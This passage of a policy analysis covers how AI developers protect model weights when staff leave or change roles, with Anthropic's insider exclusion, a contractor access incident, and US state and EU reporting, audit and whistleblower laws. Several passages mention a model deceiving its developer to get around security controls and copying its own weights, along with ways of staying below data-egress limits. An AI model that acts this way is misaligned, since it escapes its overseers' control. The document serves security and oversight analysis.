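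A cap on the total each person can send out can deal with slow copying better. If the limit were 50 gigabytes every three months without a review, copying the full model would take ten years, and the shrunken model two and a half. But engineers who regularly move large files would need exceptions, and some of them probably have access to the weights.

Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary in 2025. It hoped eventually to set limits on outgoing data so low that removing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Introducing the controls had already been useful because it forced Anthropic to learn which data was leaving its systems.

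### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

The main limit of ASL-3 for staff turnover is that it does not aim to stop the people who work on weights. In a footnote to its policy, reproduced in the May 2025 report, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of risk from insiders:

- **Basic insider risk** comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
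- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

ASL-3 covers basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones. An insider counts as sophisticated because of the access they can get, regardless of skill. A new engineer who can ask for an hour's access to a checkpoint is therefore a sophisticated insider, while a talented hacker in the marketing department is a basic one.

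An engineer who looks after weights and then resigns is therefore outside the protection target, at least until the company removes her right to request access. Anthropic's definition would also exclude someone in Ding's position, if he had been authorised to work with weights instead of chip designs. A mover who leaves the training team for a product job becomes a basic insider again only when the old access is gone, so the target does not cover the mover during the exposure window.

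The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim the controls would stop these employees. The controls still apply to them, and two-party approval applies to hardly anyone else, because few others can request access.

The definition could cover many people, because every server that answers users' questions processes weights, and the excluded group may include everyone who can administer such a server. Anthropic's broad definition of access leaves more people outside its target, whereas the similarly broad definition in the US rules on dangerous pathogens brings more people under control.

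Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective that day, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It did not affect protection against outside hackers, but it removed the commitment most relevant to departing staff. RAND's similarly named SL3 covers insiders acting alone, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

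The February 2026 report kept the exclusion and said that defending against such people would take more investment than the company had yet made. The August report kept it too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said then that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. This candor is probably better than a promise the company can't keep. It also means that a statement that Anthropic meets ASL-3 is not evidence that it could stop a departing custodian.

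### The staff of cloud partners

Customers can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of the people who run those cloud services may be able to access the weights, and their employers decide when they join, change roles and leave. A critic and Anthropic staff have argued publicly about whether Anthropic has promised to protect its weights from these workers.

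The critic's essay argues that Anthropic is probably missing its own security commitments. ASL-3 explicitly covers corporate espionage teams, and the cloud companies have the opportunity and a commercial motive to take the weights. He argues that Anthropic does not meet its standard if it cannot stop these companies.

An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope, and pointed to the change of 14 May 2025. On that reading, someone at a cloud company with persistent access to systems that process weights is a sophisticated insider. The critic objected that everyone he had talked to took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He also found it odd that the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind would count as insiders with authorised access, and said it was unclear whether Anthropic would consider it a security breach if one of them copied Claude to a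 personal computer.

The critic accepted, as a partial answer, that a person may be authorised to run the servers without being authorised to move the weights to new machines, so an unlogged copy would still be a breach. But he thought this left hundreds of people outside Anthropic with the means and motive to take the weights, and that readers of the policy would not have guessed that it excluded these people.

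Another interpretation is that cloud staff are not insiders, because the policy has a separate requirement for "third-party environments". The May 2025 report partly supports this by requiring partners to have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including protection against insider threats, audit logs and approval of access. But Anthropic's own controls do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, so a partner could have equivalent controls and the same gap.

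The critic seems right about how an ordinary reader would understand "insider", but Anthropic's staff have the stronger argument on the narrower point that the amended definition refers to access, not to who employs someone. For turnover, it matters in practice whether a cloud company tells Anthropic when an engineer with access to the weights leaves, and Anthropic has not published whether this happens. Anthropic expects the problem to grow. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists new computing capacity from providers whose security varies as one of the trends that make weights harder to protect.

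### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had been using its models without permission. They worked for data-labelling vendors, companies whose staff rate and correct models' answers. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview.

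The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said the contractors had not taken model weights or reached customer data. Closing the route was therefore enough to end their use of the models. This is probably the incident Anthropic was already investigating when Fortune reported unauthorised access through a vendor that month.

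The incident involved people whose hiring and departures another company manages, although turnover did not cause it, as far as Anthropic has disclosed. An API key obtained through a flaw might not be linked to the person using it. A dismissed contractor's copy of the key could therefore still work, even if the vendor reported the dismissal promptly and the contractor's account was closed within the hour. Anthropic learned of the misuse from a tip, so its own monitoring apparently did not detect it first.

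The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and that the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. Frequent turnover gives an attacker more chances to be hired and creates more accounts to close.

Late notice adds up quickly with so many people. Suppose 20,000 people work on the platforms at any one time and half of them leave each year, or about 27 a day. If their vendors report each departure a week late, then on an average day around

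27 × 7 ≈ 190

former workers still have accounts that work. These are illustrative numbers, and the platforms give access to models and not to weights. But the same multiplication applies to technicians at a cloud company, where the number would be far smaller and the access more dangerous.

In response to reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) advised companies to remove departing contractors' access to AI vendor environments as rigorously as they would remove access to their own production accounts. It also recommended short-lived credentials. These seem more dependable, because a key that lasts a day will expire even if the vendor reports nothing.

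### Plans for 2027

Anthropic publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. One goal could help detect staff who copy files before giving notice. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Such a system might detect a slow transfer that stays below the egress limit. It would also raise false alarms about honest staff, particularly those whose work has just changed.

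Anthropic's second goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, partly to protect weights. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to this work because it is building more of its own. That should settle part of the argument about cloud partners for those sites, but Anthropic will have to manage the departures of technicians and guards there itself.

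In February 2026 Anthropic also listed more ambitious security projects it might try. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes two that bear directly on turnover: continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles, and having all staff, including researchers, use models through an interface instead of handling the raw weights. Anthropic chose two other projects, a small-scale test of working under extreme security and a way to verify which weights produced a given output.

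The interface would probably have done the most to close the gap in ASL-3, since fewer employees would then have been sophisticated insiders. Some people would still have had to administer the servers behind it. In a handover, a successor could use the verification project to confirm that the running model uses the expected weights and that the previous custodian has not replaced them.

Anthropic has made more progress than it expected in its test of extreme security. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Isolation makes it harder to send weights out over a network, but people still have to bring the weights in and maintain the machines.

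Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee. This may help staff to cooperate, and it lets them notice if the company falls behind. It also means that departing employees may know more about the company's defences than an outside attacker could easily learn, so the controls have to work against someone who has read the plan.

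None of these plans has yet extended the protection target to sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the August report still excluded these insiders. In November Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It is unclear whether this affects the protection of weights.

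The newer versions of the policy also give Anthropic more freedom to change its controls. Earlier versions listed required controls, an approach Anthropic came to consider "overly rigid". It now promises protections at least as rigorous as the present ones, but it could replace two-party approval with another control that it judged equally good.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI described similar access controls in a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure. More than one person must approve access to storage that contains sensitive weights, and the access system can grant temporary permissions. OpenAI also restricts outgoing network traffic to approved destinations, which can stop a transfer to a personal cloud account, whereas a limit on transfer speed only slows it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not say how long permissions last or how many people can obtain them.

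The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead match dangerous capabilities with recommended levels on RAND's security scale, so that more dangerous models get stronger protection. The framework describes which attackers Google thinks a model should withstand, but covers the controls that employees encounter in less detail. Neither company's document appears to set a public deadline for removing access when someone leaves or changes teams.

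These differences in what the companies publish are weak evidence about their actual security. Google might have the best departure procedure of the three and not describe it publicly.

### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic's published descriptions of its weight security leave out most of the facts that would show how well it handles turnover:

- how soon it removes a leaver's or mover's right to request weights
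- how many people can request access, and how many can approve it
- how long each permission lasts
- who is the custodian of each set of weights, and whether a successor counts the copies at a handover
- how soon vendors and cloud partners must report departures

Anthropic also withholds some of what it writes about its controls. According to ai.rud.is, the August report has caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and does not show which controls they concern. A caveat might be trivial, or it might mean that a control does not yet cover one of the places where weights are stored.

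There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of custodians to decide whom to approach, and a thief who knew the exact egress limit could more easily stay below it. The reasons are weaker for revocation times. A thief gains little from learning that the company closes accounts within four hours, and if it takes four weeks, the company should fix that whether or not it publishes the figure.

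*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and risk reports for making the company more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, it had not done so by mid-August. An outside reviewer could examine the exact figures in confidence, and Anthropic could publish a range, for example by stating whether its longest exposure window in the past year was under a day, under a week or longer.

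## AI laws: reporting, audit and penalties

Anthropic decides most of what it tells the public about its weights. Since January 2026, California has been able to sue a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them address insiders in some way, but none of the three state laws requires a company to report that a custodian of weights has resigned, or that someone has copied the weights, unless the copying leads to injury, death or enormous damage.

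### Who has to comply

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same definitions.

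The revenue test leaves out some companies that departing engineers might found. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model in its first year, when it would have no revenue from the year before. It would have to report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

A company that only hosts another company's model weights is not a frontier developer of that model under these laws. If one of the host's technicians resigns, the laws do not require the host to tell the developer, so the developer needs a contract that does.

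The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The code binds only its signatories, and other developers have to show compliance another way.

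| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

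### What a company has to write down

Each state requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of the framework's ten topics is how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Internal parties" must include employees, so a framework that discusses only hackers would be incomplete.

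The word "unreleased" is ambiguous because customers may use a model through the developer's servers for years while its weights stay private. The clause probably covers any weights the developer has not made public, since those are the ones a thief would want, but a developer could argue that it covers only models that have not launched.

Delaney and colleagues point out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the plan. The company must describe what it does and then do it. Suppose one developer promises to remove a leaver's access within 24 hours, and another promises to remove it "promptly". If both take three days, the first has broken its plan, and the second can argue that it has not. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. New York's law reduces that incentive a little because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they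 handle each topic, while California and Illinois require them only to describe how they approach it.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. In May 2025, before any of these laws took effect, Anthropic revised its framework to exclude all insiders with access to weights, and called the revision minor. A company that made such a change now would have to decide whether it was material.

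Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that wrongly claimed to have removed every leaver's access might have this defence if it had tested old accounts and missed an unknown bug. The defence would be harder to make if the developer had only counted closed tickets.

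The EU code says more about insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage, and must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The code also calls for a registry of where unreleased weights are stored and regular reviews of who may access them. This is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring a custody record. Regular reviews should catch access that staff have kept after changing roles, although the exposure lasts until the next review.

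### Three events under each law

The laws can be compared by what a company would have to do after three events:

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A custodian of weights resigns | Nothing | A new filing if the custodian is one of the company's named contacts | No report |
| A former employee's access still works | No report, but possibly a breach of the company's framework | The same; in Illinois an auditor may also record it | No report unless a serious incident follows |
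| Someone copies the weights | A report only if death, injury or catastrophic damage follows | The same | A report within five days |

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement that names a first, second and third contact for the regulator. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and sooner if the information changes materially. The departure of a named contact would probably count as a material change. Pathogen laboratories have a similar duty to report the loss of their Responsible Official, but a developer's contact only has to answer the regulator's questions and may not know where the weights are.

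Both states prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current statement, so an outdated contact could in theory put the company's whole business there in breach. But the fine for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

Leaving a former employee's account open may breach the company's framework, if the framework promised to close it, but the company does not have to report the open account. Even if the former employee uses the account to read weights, the duty to report depends on the harm that follows. All three states count unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only when it results in death or bodily injury. A second category of incident covers harm from a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion of damage in a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.

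Suppose a former engineer copies a model's weights on 1 March and the company finds out on 10 March. On 1 June somebody uses the copy in an attack that injures several people, and the company learns of the connection on 3 June. If the company has signed the EU code, it would have to report the theft by 15 March. It would have until 6 June to report to New York and Illinois, and until 18 June to report to California. If nobody connected the attack with the stolen copy, the company might never have to report to the states.

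In all three states, a company must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a strict reading, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, even if the thief is dangerous.

Under these laws, a model that deceives its developer to get around security controls can trigger a report even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report within 72 hours that a model used deception to get past the controls and copied its own weights, but it would not have to report the same act by an engineer.

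The case for a high reporting threshold is much stronger for leftover accounts than for confirmed copies of frontier weights, which ought to be rare. If companies had to report every suspicious login, the regulator would have little time for serious incidents, and companies might look less hard for problems because each one they found would create paperwork. Prompt reporting of a confirmed copy could let the regulator warn other developers or ask the police to search for it, while after a three-month delay it could mostly just investigate.

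The injury condition also makes it harder to interpret the lack of known thefts by departing staff. Pathogen laboratories must report any theft they notice, so a year without reports suggests that they noticed none. An AI company in the United States that discovers a theft of weights does not have to tell these state regulators unless the theft meets the injury condition.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed removing the injury condition. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, would require developers to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days. They would still not have to report that someone had read the weights through a forgotten account unless that person also took or maliciously altered them.

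### Audits and penalties

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would also have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

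NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as a check on whether companies meet their own standards. The auditor can therefore examine departures closely if the framework sets a deadline for removing access, but has much less to test if the only requirement is to remove it "promptly". The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. A good auditor could use this duty to ask who looks after the weights and what happened when the last custodian left, though the law does not require auditors to ask this.

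The auditors see sensitive material, and they change jobs too. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on the premises. These rules should reduce what an auditor can take to a later employer. Anthropic's proposal suggests stricter rules for independent evaluators, such as a waiting period before they accept certain jobs. It also warns that companies may shop around for the most lenient evaluator, which seems a risk in Illinois, where the developer chooses the auditor.

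The American penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Under the AI Act, a European company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Anthropic has proposed that American penalties, too, should rise with global revenue and with repeated violations.

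In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. If a company's weights leak because a cloud partner or vendor forgot to close an account, the company would have to rely on its contract or a trade-secret suit to recover its losses.

### Evidence about insiders

Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The laws largely let the company decide what goes in the summary. Delaney and colleagues therefore proposed a report in April 2026 that would satisfy the California and New York laws and the EU code.

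They divide the risk into two kinds: models that misbehave on their own, and insiders who misuse, steal or maliciously alter them. For each, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity. In the case of insiders, it would provide evidence such as the following:

- **Means:** how much more help an internal model gives with biological, chemical or cyber weapons than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
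- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk jobs, what security violations have occurred, and how many staff it has flagged for concerning behaviour.
- **Opportunity:** who may use, fine-tune or copy a model, roughly how many people have each type of access, how the company monitors them, and what happened in past breaches.

The section on opportunity is the most useful for staff turnover. Its questions cover the weights of retired but capable models, which a company might otherwise forget when it counts who has access. They also cover how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters. These versions would be particularly useful to a thief because they may refuse fewer dangerous requests.

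The number of people with access on a given day gives little information about departures. If a company reports 50 people with access to weights in March and 50 in June, the same 50 may have stayed throughout, or ten may have left and ten joined. The leavers' keys may also have kept working, which the count would miss if it covered only current employees. The report would be more informative if it also gave the number of leavers and movers in the period, the longest exposure window, and the number of old credentials the company had tested.

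Under the proposal, a company would send an update within 14 days, rather than wait for its next quarterly report, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity had risen enough to undermine its earlier case for safety. An ordinary resignation would not require an update, but discovering that a former custodian could still read the weights might, because it would show that the company had underestimated the opportunity for theft.

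### Public or confidential reports

Delaney and colleagues propose sending regulators the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, separate from the report on misbehaving models, because someone who knew the access rules, monitoring methods and vetting process could use them to plan a theft. They compare this with penetration tests, in which security staff try to break into a system. Companies rarely publish the results of those tests.

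Secrecy seems justified for methods, as it is for Anthropic's exact egress limit. Some statistics may also be sensitive. If a small company reports that it flagged two people in three months, their colleagues may guess who they are.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing companies or noticing when one falls behind, so a regulator with few security experts may be the only check. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if regulators can assess them. As a compromise, Anthropic proposes that companies describe their security programmes to the public in general terms and give the details to a government agency on request. It also proposes regular penetration tests that cover insiders, with the types of finding and the progress of repairs reported to the agency.

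A confidential annex creates its own custody problem because it puts information about several companies' weaknesses in one government office, whose staff also resign and change roles. California limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know. All three states exempt these reports from public records requests. These rules do not ensure that an official who moves to another department loses access that day.

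More officials may soon have access to confidential AI safety reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share these reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which could help small states that have no AI experts. States would also have to remove one another's departing staff from the system, much as pathogen laboratories have to warn each other about visiting scientists.

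### Monitoring, confidentiality and whistleblowers

The controls that stop an insider from stealing weights can also stop an honest employee from reporting that the company protects the weights poorly. For example, an engineer may have to search the access logs to show that a former colleague's account still works. The logs also record that search, and a company that uses AI to look for suspicious insiders might flag it.

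California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A custodian of weights should qualify in either state. California defines an incident more broadly for this purpose than for company reports. The broader definition includes theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property, which makes it easier for security staff to qualify but does not require companies to report more thefts.

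In both states, a company may not prevent or punish reports by covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the state's AI law, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency management agency. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or competitors, so a confidentiality agreement can still forbid an engineer to show a security plan to a newspaper or a new employer.

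Vague wording in a framework can protect the company from a penalty, but it can also weaken the protection of its staff. If the company has promised to remove access within 24 hours and an employee finds a departed colleague's account still working after a month, she can report a breach of the law. If the company promised only to act promptly, she may have to show that the account creates a specific danger of catastrophe, which is much harder.

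Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except for any report in which they are accused. The laws do not limit how companies monitor their systems, so keeping the channel anonymous is up to the company. It should probably run the channel outside the systems that its insider-threat team can search.

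California gives employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This could matter if a company revokes a custodian's access a day after she makes such a report. The company could more easily show that the timing was routine if it applied a fixed rule to everyone who changes roles than if it decided case by case. The law expressly allows companies to discipline or dismiss staff for unrelated conduct.

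Protection for people who have already left is less clear. Both states define covered employees by their responsibilities and do not mention former staff or contractors. Both forbid companies to sign or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so a gag clause signed at an exit interview should be invalid, at least while the person is still employed. Anthropic's proposal would also protect contractors. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though other laws may protect staff there.

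A leaving certificate can respect these rules by stating that it does not restrict reports to the authorities, while still requiring the return of every file. The right to disclose information does not obviously include a right to keep documents, and an engineer who wants to report poor security has little reason to take the weights. A log entry, or a description of where to find it, would usually be enough for a regulator to start asking questions. An engineer who returns all the evidence has to trust the company not to delete it, so reporting before the last day is safer.

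### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot have penalised anyone under these laws yet, because neither law takes effect until 1 January 2027. In California and the EU, where the rules already apply, it is unclear whether regulators have acted over the security of weights. California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of incidents from 1 January 2027, but the summary will be anonymised and combine cases, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether any involved weights.

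A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will administer the RAISE Act, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must register by 1 January. The state may act against those that do not, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the developers' frameworks, which may give New York some of the outside scrutiny that Illinois gets from audits.

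DIGIT can also make rules, a power that Pozza, Scott and White list among the law's main features in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, so it might be able to require developers to report copied weights before anyone is hurt. A developer might object that the legislature included the injury condition deliberately. California's annual review is narrower. Its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of an incident.
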